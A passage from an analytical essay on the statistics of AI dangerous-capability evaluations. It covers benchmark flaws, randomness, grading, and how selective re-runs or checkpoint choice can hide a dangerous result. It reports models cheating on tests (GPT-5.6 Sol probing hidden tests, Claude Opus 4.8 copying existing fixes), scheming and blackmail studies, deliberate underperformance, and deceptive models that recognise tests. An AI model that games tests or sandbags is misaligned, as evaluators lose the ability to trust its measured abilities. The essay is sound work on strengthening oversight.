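The consequences of a mistake also differ. If Google quarantines a test and misses a bug, it can usually fix the product later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Software engineers can therefore reasonably accept a quarantine rule that would be reckless when deciding whether to release a model.

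### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

The clearest recent examples of retired evaluations are general coding tests, not dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model must write a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

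OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Often the hidden tests checked for details that the instructions had not mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a model that wrote a correct fix under another name would fail.

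The company also found that the models' training data had included some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The leaked answers inflated scores that the flawed tests had lowered. At least 82 problems were nearly impossible to solve fairly, so a model without leaked answers was unlikely to score much above 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent, so any further rise might have come mostly from leaked answers.

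This audit supports using inconsistent results to decide where to look for faults, but not as proof that faults exist. The engineers found no serious flaw in about four in ten of the problems that o3 had not solved consistently. The model was probably not good enough to solve those problems reliably.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Even if only 200 were broken, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that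 checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, overly strict tests could miss a capability the model has, and lax tests could indicate one it lacks.

OpenAI published its methods and the share of tasks affected, along with examples for SWE-bench Verified, so outsiders can judge whether retirement was justified. It also warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for a model, and its Preparedness Framework includes tracking progress in coding. But neither audit contains a rule for excluding a dangerous-capability evaluation because its results vary. A coding test is also much easier to retire than a company's only test of whether a model can help someone work with viruses. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only about five months, which suggests that finding a sound replacement could take a long time.

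### The dispute over scheming evaluations

Researchers have had a related argument about tests for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research to attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

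Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that studies of scheming also rely too much on anecdotes and often lack control conditions. In one study of chess, for example, researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, though the model may have just played badly. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so, but this may show only that they follow instructions.

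Several researchers replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said his team had closed off the harmless options to see what the models would do. Supporters of such work say it shows what a model can do under particular conditions, even if not what it will usually do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that critics were lumping careful studies in with weak ones, though Summerfield and colleagues had praised the controls in a study he led and said their criticisms did not apply to every paper. Sören Mindermann, another researcher on the blackmail study, agreed that the field needed better training in experimental design, but thought it would also keep needing faster, less rigorous work because models change so quickly.

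Summerfield and colleagues consider the argument that an anecdote is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repetition can show which. This point is strong for propensity but weaker for capability, because a model is very unlikely to take control of a backup server by mistake.

They also refuse to accept weaker evidence just because the stakes are high. This is compatible with the cautious default that the AI companies use, because in the cost rule the stakes change only the cut-off, not the experts' estimate of the danger.

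Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* distinguishes two uses of evaluations. Showing that a capability exists is enough to identify a threat, but deciding how much effort the threat deserves requires measuring how often the behaviour would occur. Poor measurements direct money and researchers to the wrong problems and damage the field's credibility. Mayne concedes that frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but he thinks this comparison leaves out some of the harm.

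Summerfield and colleagues argue that a capability is less worrying if the model does not tend to use it unasked, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That offers little reassurance about misuse, since a compliant model will also obey a criminal. Their criticism is therefore a better reason to improve the server test than to ignore it. As a control, the developer could give the same task to a model known to be too weak for it. If the scoring script recorded successes for that model too, the test would need repair. If it recorded none over many runs, the two original successes would be much harder to dismiss.

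## Whether the variation comes from the model or from the test

Ten runs alone cannot show whether the model or the test caused a mixed result, because models that differ greatly in danger can produce the same record. People who would block the release after two successes in ten runs assume that the model really did take over the backup server twice, while those who would set the evaluation aside suspect a problem with the network, the tools or the scoring script.

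When a model succeeds in two of ten runs, the risk depends on whether the test is sound. If it is, and the model's true success rate is 20 per cent, an attacker with five tries has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a crashing tool ruined half the runs of a model that would otherwise succeed 40 per cent of the time, an attacker with working tools has a 92 per cent chance in five tries. If the scoring script mistook a restart for a takeover both times, the attacker may have no chance.

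When broken equipment causes the variation, evaluators have reason to repair it and repeat the runs. Repairing the test won't remove variation in what the model itself achieves, which is evidence about how dangerous the model is. Agreeing on the cause gives people a shared understanding of the model, though they may still disagree about how many tries an attacker gets or how much harm a delay would do.

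### Random choice of words

Testers can use a setting called temperature to adjust how randomly a language model picks its words. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at high temperatures it often picks less likely ones.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary for AI agents that write software. They combined three openly available models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though its settings were identical each time.

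The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that spread, a model whose true average is one point below an alert threshold would have about a one in four chance of crossing it in a single run. A researcher would need about nine runs of the whole benchmark to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of two points, and about 36 runs to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of one point.

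Results on individual problems varied far more than the total scores. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4 per cent of the problems on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5 per cent on all five (pass^5). So on about 37 per cent of the problems, five attempts would give a mixture of successes and failures. The total score varied little because good luck on some problems offset bad luck on others. This offsetting may not happen in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a single task can be the one that matters.

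If every problem had been equally hard for this agent, it would have solved 88 per cent of them at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1 per cent every time. The real figures show that some problems were well within its ability and many were beyond it. For a large group in between, the result depended on luck. A stronger model, Devstral-2, had a smaller middle group. It solved 63.5 per cent of the problems on one attempt, 76.2 per cent at least once in five and 49.1 per cent all five times.

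Small differences between runs grow because each word the model produces depends on the words it has already produced. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs on a problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's first 93 tokens were the same in both runs, and then the wording of its plan diverged slightly. In one run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more because an early difference has more time to spread. A simulated attack with dozens of steps is one such task.

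### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Both of those Django runs used temperature zero, where the model should have written the same thing twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces such differences to the way servers handle many users at once. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the totals can shift slightly when other people's requests make the server busier. If two words are almost equally likely, that shift can change which one the model picks.

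The company's engineers asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers matched. Their method was slower, and in a trial with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

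A developer would be mistaken to use this method simply to make the variation disappear. If the calculations, the instructions and the network are all identical, ten runs at temperature zero are ten copies of one run. The server-hacking model would succeed in all ten or in none, perhaps depending on how the instructions happened to be worded, and an attacker can reword them.

A low temperature can also understate a model's ability. In the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero, though Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. Testers should therefore use the temperature at which the model is most capable. Repeatable calculations are more useful for finding the cause of a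 variable result, because any remaining differences must come from something else.

### Refusals that come and go

Randomness also affects whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of harmful prompts, found that the rate at which responses to the same prompt flipped between refusal and compliance was 7.8 per cent at a temperature of 0 and 19.4 per cent at a temperature of 1. It reports that running each prompt once would misclassify 7.6 per cent of the prompts, and it recommends at least three samples of each. Three samples may be enough to show how a model usually responds, but they rarely catch an occasional lapse.

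*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated prompts many more times. In a first experiment with Gemma 3N, a small Google model, the share of unsafe or unusable responses rose from 5.5 per cent at temperature zero to 7.6 per cent at 1. The main experiment compared four models on about 90 prompts, with 100 responses to each prompt at temperature zero. All four looked fairly safe at three responses per prompt, but more responses revealed problems in many more categories of harm. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, however, the failure rate fell from about 8 to 3 per cent as the temperature rose to 0.8.

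These studies test refusal, so they do not measure what a model can do. But if a model refuses in some runs and not in others, its ability can appear to vary. If the server-hacking model refused to continue in four of its eight unsuccessful runs, those four runs don't show whether it could have finished. A developer can check whether it could by repeating the test on a version of the model that rarely refuses.

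### Crashes, memory and time limits

The memory and processing power available to an agent can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent attempts through a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings. The strictest shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The model's success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

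Only part of that gap came from reducing equipment errors. At the strictest setting, 5.8 per cent of tasks ended in such an error. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1 per cent, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost four points. The model could now solve problems in ways that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory.

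Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers set the resource limit where crashes are rare but scores have not yet started to climb, which for Terminal-Bench was about three times the recommended resources. This is sensible for comparing coding agents, but it could be too strict for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker can rent a bigger computer and use abilities the model has only with more memory. The limits should match what the attacker could afford. A tight limit on text similarly hid part of GPT-5.5's hacking ability in AISI's test.

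The effect of extra memory depends on the tasks. When the engineers gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, scores rose by only 1.54 points. They also noticed that success rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when many people were using it, though they did not measure this. If that is right, ten runs on one busy afternoon may all be affected by the same slowdown, and spreading them over several days would make them closer to independent.

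### Scoring

A scoring method can be unreliable even when two graders usually agree. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), worked out here for 100 outputs, two graders both pass 85, both reject five and disagree about the other ten. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but because each passes 90 outputs, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance alone. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only about 0.44.

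This is a particular problem when the rare outputs are the dangerous ones. Suppose the outputs the graders rejected were the ones they judged to be successful attacks. At least one grader would have identified an attack in 15 outputs, but the graders would have agreed on only five. A developer that checks its grader on a random sample may not notice the problem. If 2 per cent of outputs are dangerous, a sample of 100 will contain about two, and a single miss will change the grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The sample therefore needs many more dangerous outputs than would turn up by chance.

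The definition of success can matter as much as the grader's accuracy. Broadwater calculated the success rate for the same 9,000 responses from Gemma 3N under two definitions. The rate was 5.4 per cent when only harmful responses counted, and 19.5 per cent when every non-refusal did. For GPT-OSS 20B, counting incoherent text as well raised the rate from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent. A company that wants a reliable chatbot may reasonably count incoherent text as a failure, but such text doesn't help an attacker.

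METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, is a more extreme case. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated on some of METR's software tasks. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and it extracted source code that revealed an expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

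| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An interval that reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is useless for any decision. It is so wide because excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest would put it far ahead of every other model.

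METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below even the High threshold in that area. METR's conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed very little to it.

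An audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, shows that scoring cheating runs as either successes or failures is unreliable. Cursor used an AI agent to review successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and found that in 63 per cent of them the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Counting those runs as failures would have cut the model's score from 87.1 to about 32 per cent. When Cursor removed access to each project's history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0 per cent, so it could apparently solve most of the problems on which it had cheated.

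The sealed test is imperfect too, because cutting off the internet may also have removed documentation that a programmer could legitimately use, and OpenAI has found many broken tasks in this benchmark. Even so, 73 per cent is much closer to the model's real ability than 32 per cent. Marking every cheating run as a failure in a hacking evaluation could therefore hide a dangerous ability.

### Human participants

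Some evaluations measure how much a model helps people, and people vary too. A developer can run a model again from the same starting point, but novices who have spent weeks learning laboratory work can't be tested as novices again, so the developer has to recruit more people to get a more precise result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

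The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, or made it more than two and a half times as high.

Other results leaned towards a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. That difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Similar numbers in each group attended fewer sessions than that, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the other, but it is still uncomfortable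 that the significance of the cell culture result depends on whether those 25 people are included.

In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of at least some benefit. In the transcripts, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning, which helps to explain why the benefit was not larger.

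The finding of "no significant difference" leaves the question unresolved, because a model that more than doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks could easily have produced the same numbers. A developer that read only that phrase might mistake it for evidence of no effect. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, over three times as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a one-sided test. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so even a precise answer would not have settled the question for later models.

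Some of this variation would also exist among real attackers, since a few novices learn quickly and most do not. An average can therefore understate the danger if the people most likely to attempt an attack are also the quickest learners. The trial provided little evidence about this. The researchers compared participants by reasoning ability, earlier experience and other factors, and found no group that gained more from the models in cell culture, but such comparisons need even more people than the main one.

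### Finding the cause

A developer can usually narrow down the cause of a variable result by changing one thing at a time. The easiest checks use runs the developer already has.

The first step is to read the transcripts and find where two runs first differ. If both are identical until a command returns different output, the environment caused the difference. If the model's own words changed first, the likely cause is random word choice or a numerical difference on the server. Bjarnason and colleagues located the first difference automatically, so a developer could do this even for very long runs. Someone should also check that the repeated runs aren't stored copies of an earlier answer. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, apparently another account of the same experiments, Broadwater (2026) reports such a check on every set of 100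 responses.

The tester can save time by checking successful and failed runs for different faults. A success could be false because of a leaked answer, a shortcut or a lenient scoring script. A failure could be misleading because of a crash, a refusal, a tight limit or a scoring script that did not recognise an unusual solution.

Regrading the saved outputs shows how much variation comes from scoring, because the outputs stay the same. If an AI grader gives different verdicts on the same transcript, that variation comes from the grader. A grader whose verdicts never change may still be consistently wrong, so an expert should score some of the transcripts without knowing the grader's verdicts. Jarmak separates whether the scoring program ran properly on the right output from whether its judgement was sound. A script that checked last week's copy of the server would have scored the wrong output,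 even if its rules were perfect.

Where possible, the script should check the state of the server instead of relying on the model's claim to have taken control. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on office work in 23 business applications, uses such checks for records and files, fixed rules for documents, and an AI grader only where rules are not enough. To keep the test the same across runs, it restores every application to a fixed starting state before each task and locks the software versions, settings and data. Without the reset, an account that the model created in one run could make the next run easier.

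Once the environment resets properly, the developer can repair any fault it has found and run the whole set again. If the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the fault probably affected the results. Changing one factor at a time shows how much each affects the success rate. Anthropic changed only the memory limit, and Cursor tried to change only the model's access to leaked answers.

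Rerunning the test on a familiar model can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. Suppose an older model used to take over the server in nine runs out of ten. If it now succeeds in five or fewer, the test has almost certainly changed, because chance alone would produce a result that poor in only about one in 600 sets of ten runs. A much weaker model, which should fail, provides the opposite check. A new model may also underperform deliberately, and none of these checks will reliably reveal it.

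### Diagnosing the two successes in ten

Suppose the developer in the server example investigates its ten runs. In both successful runs, the model found a password in an old maintenance script and used it to log in, and the server's records confirm this. An expert rescores the other eight and finds that the model also gained control in one of them, through an account that the scoring script did not check, which brings the total to three successes. Of the remaining seven runs, three ended when the command-line tool crashed, one ended in a refusal, and three ended because the model got stuck.

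Leaving out the crashes and the refusal gives three successes in six runs, or 50 per cent. That figure is too high if the crashes were more common in runs that were going badly anyway, which the Terminal-Bench experiment showed can happen. Counting all four interrupted runs as failures gives 30 per cent, which is probably too low. The developer should therefore fix the tool, correct the scoring script and switch to a version of the model that rarely refuses, then start a fresh set of runs.

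If the model succeeds in 12 of 30 new runs, its estimated success rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 23 to 59 per cent. Repairing the test has made the model look more dangerous, but it has also removed most of the disagreement, provided that the capability threshold concerns attacks of about this difficulty. The model has verified successes, its success rate is far above a 1 per cent limit, nobody can still call the test broken, and experts have good reason to take the result seriously.

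The investigation might instead show that both original successes were server restarts that the script wrongly recorded as takeovers. Suppose the developer corrects the script, finds no other fault and sees no success in 30 new runs. Someone who would block the model only after a verified success could now release it, but someone who wants proof that the success rate is below 1 per cent could not, because 30 runs without a success do not rule out a rate as high as 9.5 per cent.

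## How re-runs and exclusions can hide a dangerous result, and rules that prevent it

Repairing a faulty test and running it again is good practice. But re-running tests only after unwelcome results can make a dangerous model look safe, even though every number the developer reports is accurate. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff may sincerely believe that each adverse result was a glitch, especially with a release date approaching.

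### Repeating a test until it is clean

Suppose a model's true success rate on the backup server is 20 per cent. The chance that ten runs contain no success is 0.8^10, or 10.7 per cent. If the developer allows itself five sets of ten runs and keeps any clean one, the chance that it gets at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.8^10)^5 = 43.3%

Pooling the runs removes this advantage. If the developer must count all fifty together, the result is clean only if none of them succeeds. The chance of that is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000, the same as if the developer had planned a single test of fifty runs.

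| True success rate | One set of ten is clean | At least one of five sets is clean | All fifty runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 43.3% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 88.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 90.4% | over 99.9% | 60.5% |

With no limit on repeats, a clean set will eventually turn up. At a 20 per cent success rate, this takes about nine sets on average, or 93 runs. AISI's simulated network costs $85 a run, so 93 runs would cost about $7,900.

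A clean result is weaker evidence if the developer selected it. In the earlier example, ten clean runs lowered the experts' estimate of danger from 5 to 0.7 per cent, under their cut-off of 1 per cent. But suppose the developer ran five sets of ten and reported only a clean one. A model below the capability threshold would almost always produce at least one clean set, and a model above it would do so 43.3 per cent of the time. The experts' estimate should therefore fall only to about 2.2 per cent, which is too high for release, but they will release the model if they don't know about the other four sets.

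The developer can also change the test slightly each time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can vary the prompt, temperature, random seed and the way they extract answers, and that extra runs are cheap enough to make such searching routine and largely invisible. With four wordings, three temperatures and two scoring scripts, a developer has 24 versions of its test. If the model's success rate is 20 per cent in every version and each version is run ten times, the developer has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one in which the model fails all ten runs.

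### Voiding, averaging and demoting

Another way to lose successes is to check them more strictly than failures. Suppose a determined reader could find a reason to void half of all runs, such as a slow network or an ambiguous instruction. A developer that reads only the successful runs will void half the successes and none of the failures. A true success rate of 20 per cent then looks like

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) = 11.1%

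If the developer keeps running the evaluation until it has ten valid runs, the chance that all ten are clean rises from 10.7 to 30.8 per cent. If it had applied the same standard to every run, it would also have voided half the clean runs, and the observed rate of dangerous results would have stayed at 20 per cent on average.

A developer that chooses the measure after the runs has even more freedom. Suppose two of ten runs succeed, a success rate of 20 per cent. Pass@5, the chance that five runs drawn at random from those ten include at least one success, is about 78 per cent. The estimate of pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, is zero because only two runs succeeded. The developer could truthfully report any of these figures. It has similar freedom in scoring disputed runs. METR published all three of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer could have published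 only the lowest.

Averaging across tasks can hide a dangerous result on one of them. Suppose the developer combines the ten runs on the server with ten runs on each of 62 other tasks, none of which the model solves. The total is two successes in 630 runs, or 0.3 per cent. A test that allows two successes needs 628 runs to show that a rate is below 1 per cent, so the model meets that limit even though it took over the server in two of ten runs. An attacker would pick the task that works, so the developer should apply the limit to each task separately.

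The developer can also make a test advisory after it gives an adverse result, so that it can no longer block release. Suppose one hacking test detects 80 per cent of models above the threshold and another detects 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the two together detect 84 per cent. The better test will usually raise an alarm first, and if the developer then makes it advisory, only the test that detects 20 per cent can still block release.

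Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.5, though openly and with some justification. Anthropic's next threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and it had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule this out. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic still ruled the threshold out, partly because it surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily and none believed it could do that job. The company added that it did not expect these tests to be "load-bearing" in future. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, which would meet the threshold's main extra requirement anyway.

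Anthropic had a reason to look further, because the tests used short, well-defined tasks, and a model can solve many of those without being able to manage weeks of research. But it gave the survey this role because the model had reached the scores, and the people surveyed worked for the company. Eight months later, Zvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, meaning models had reached the top of their range, and that he saw no sign of Anthropic fixing them.

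### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers save many checkpoints of a model during training and often test several. If five checkpoints each have a 20 per cent success rate on a dangerous task, and the developer tests each one ten times and releases any that fails every run, there is a 43.3 per cent chance that at least one will qualify for release.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a broader version of this objection to Anthropic's alignment tests for Claude 4, which concern how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints, used the results to guide training, and followed an implicit rule to continue until enough of the tests came out well. Any model released under such a rule will have done well on the tests, however it behaves elsewhere. A model could pass because it is deceptive and recognises tests, because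 it has learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or because it was lucky and would fail similar tests that were not used for selection.

Researchers who worked on Anthropic's assessment disputed this account. One replied that the company had trained directly only against mundane problems, such as compliance with harmful requests, and had not tried very hard to improve the model's results on the assessment. But the same person conceded that inventing new tests along the way only postpones the problem, because the developer still stops when its best methods no longer find anything. Another said that when training had drawn heavily on one test, the team gave more weight to others, though it had kept no test strictly separate until the end. The researchers also pointed out that Anthropic had not used the alignment tests to justify release. It considered Claude Opus 4 safe because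 the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. That judgment depends on the dangerous-capability evaluations, where the same question about selection arises.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* defends using a test to select a model, as long as nobody trains the model to pass it. Selecting a model this way is like asking passers-by to translate a French phrase until one succeeds, which will probably find someone who speaks French. Training a model against the test is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation, because people who speak no French will look it up. Selection still helps little when few candidate models are aligned. If an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1 to only 2 per cent when 1 per cent of candidates are aligned, and from 50 to 67 per cent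 when half are.

That calculation treats each candidate as a separate draw, so the number that failed before one passed makes no difference. But checkpoints from a single training run are related, because a later one usually keeps most of what an earlier one could do. If four checkpoints took over the server and the fifth did not in any of its ten runs, the developer should ask what changed between them. The fifth may really have lost the ability if the developer deliberately removed hacking knowledge from the model, but luck is a better explanation if only the model's tone changed.

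Fresh runs on the chosen checkpoint can rule out luck. A model with a 20 per cent success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in fifty runs. Fresh runs are less useful if the model has learned the test, so the developer also needs tests that were not used in training or selection. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the argument about French speakers, observes that developers already train on many imperfect signs of alignment, and that how well they can still measure alignment depends on the signs they leave out. Nostalgebraist suggested using some tests much less often, ideally only once, after all other work on the model has finished.

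For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted every score that any checkpoint had achieved, with some checkpoints doing better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. A developer that picked the lowest scores instead could take its biology score from one checkpoint and its hacking score from another, and so describe a harmless model that it had never built. Counting the highest score slightly exaggerates a model's ability, which is the safer error in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If five equally able checkpoints have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as was typical in the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

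In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results from the final checkpoint unless it specified otherwise, and based its verdict on the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints. The trend makes a lucky final score easier to notice. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier checkpoint without safety training, because some of the tests tended to provoke refusals. That is a good reason to switch checkpoints, but Anthropic states in the card's summary of findings that all the evaluations used the final checkpoint, so readers must check the detailed section to learn which checkpoint produced which score.

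### The precedent of registered clinical trials

Drug companies have a similar incentive to report good results and leave out bad ones. According to *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, this incentive created a culture in medicine that often buried or played down evidence that drugs had side effects or didn't work. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and get them approved, before the trial starts. *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans*, the Australian Treasury's guide for people who run randomised trials of government programmes, explains that evaluators register a trial by writing a step-by-step plan and entering the trial in a public registry, which records the time.

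A registry exposes selective repetition because companies register each trial before anyone knows its result. If a company registers five trials and publishes one, outsiders can ask about the other four and compare the published analysis with the registered plan. Carro and colleagues report that registration tends to reduce false positives, which in drug trials are ineffective drugs that appear to work.

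A registered test can still be too small to detect a dangerous capability. Kaur notes that regulators once accepted the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require registered trials with enough participants to detect the harm in question. Similarly, if a model fails all ten runs of a registered test, the result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

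Registration is easier to evade for AI evaluations than for clinical trials, and harder to do in public. A second drug trial needs new patients and a lot of money, while a developer can repeat many AI evaluations overnight. It could try several versions of a test privately and register one that found no danger. To prevent this, the evaluation software would have to record every run automatically, including informal ones. A public plan could also reveal hazardous tasks or let the answers leak into training data. One solution is to publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan. The hash doesn't reveal what the plan contains, but it lets people check later that nobody has changed it. The registry would still have to count the hashes, or a developer could register twenty plans and reveal only the most convenient one.

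### Rules for a release gate

Writing the rules before the runs is the safeguard with the most published support. Kaur wants developers to register the kinds of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state at least what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party, which guards against "goal-post shifting". If the plan also fixes k, the checkpoint, the scoring method and the way of combining tasks, the developer cannot choose them to suit the result. Carro and colleagues let evaluators depart from the plan if they document and justify the change, which seems sensible for tests that often break.

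Very few people seem to preregister their evaluation plans yet. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, which promotes software for making such plans verifiable, cites a survey of 635 benchmarks in which the entry for preregistration was filled in for 0.0 per cent. A figure of zero is hard to dismiss, even though the paper's author has an interest in showing a gap and a survey of benchmarks is weak evidence about the private plans of AI companies.

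Drug manufacturing offers a good model for rules on voiding runs. Manufacturers test samples from each batch before selling it, and a result outside the limits set for the drug, called "out of specification", can lead to the batch being rejected. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) explains how the FDA thinks manufacturers should evaluate such results. According to GMPSOP, a trade source on these procedures, a laboratory cannot void the first result on the basis of clean retests alone and has to identify a specific cause. By the same rule, if an AI model completes a dangerous task once and then fails it in ten further runs, those failures are no reason to void the first run.

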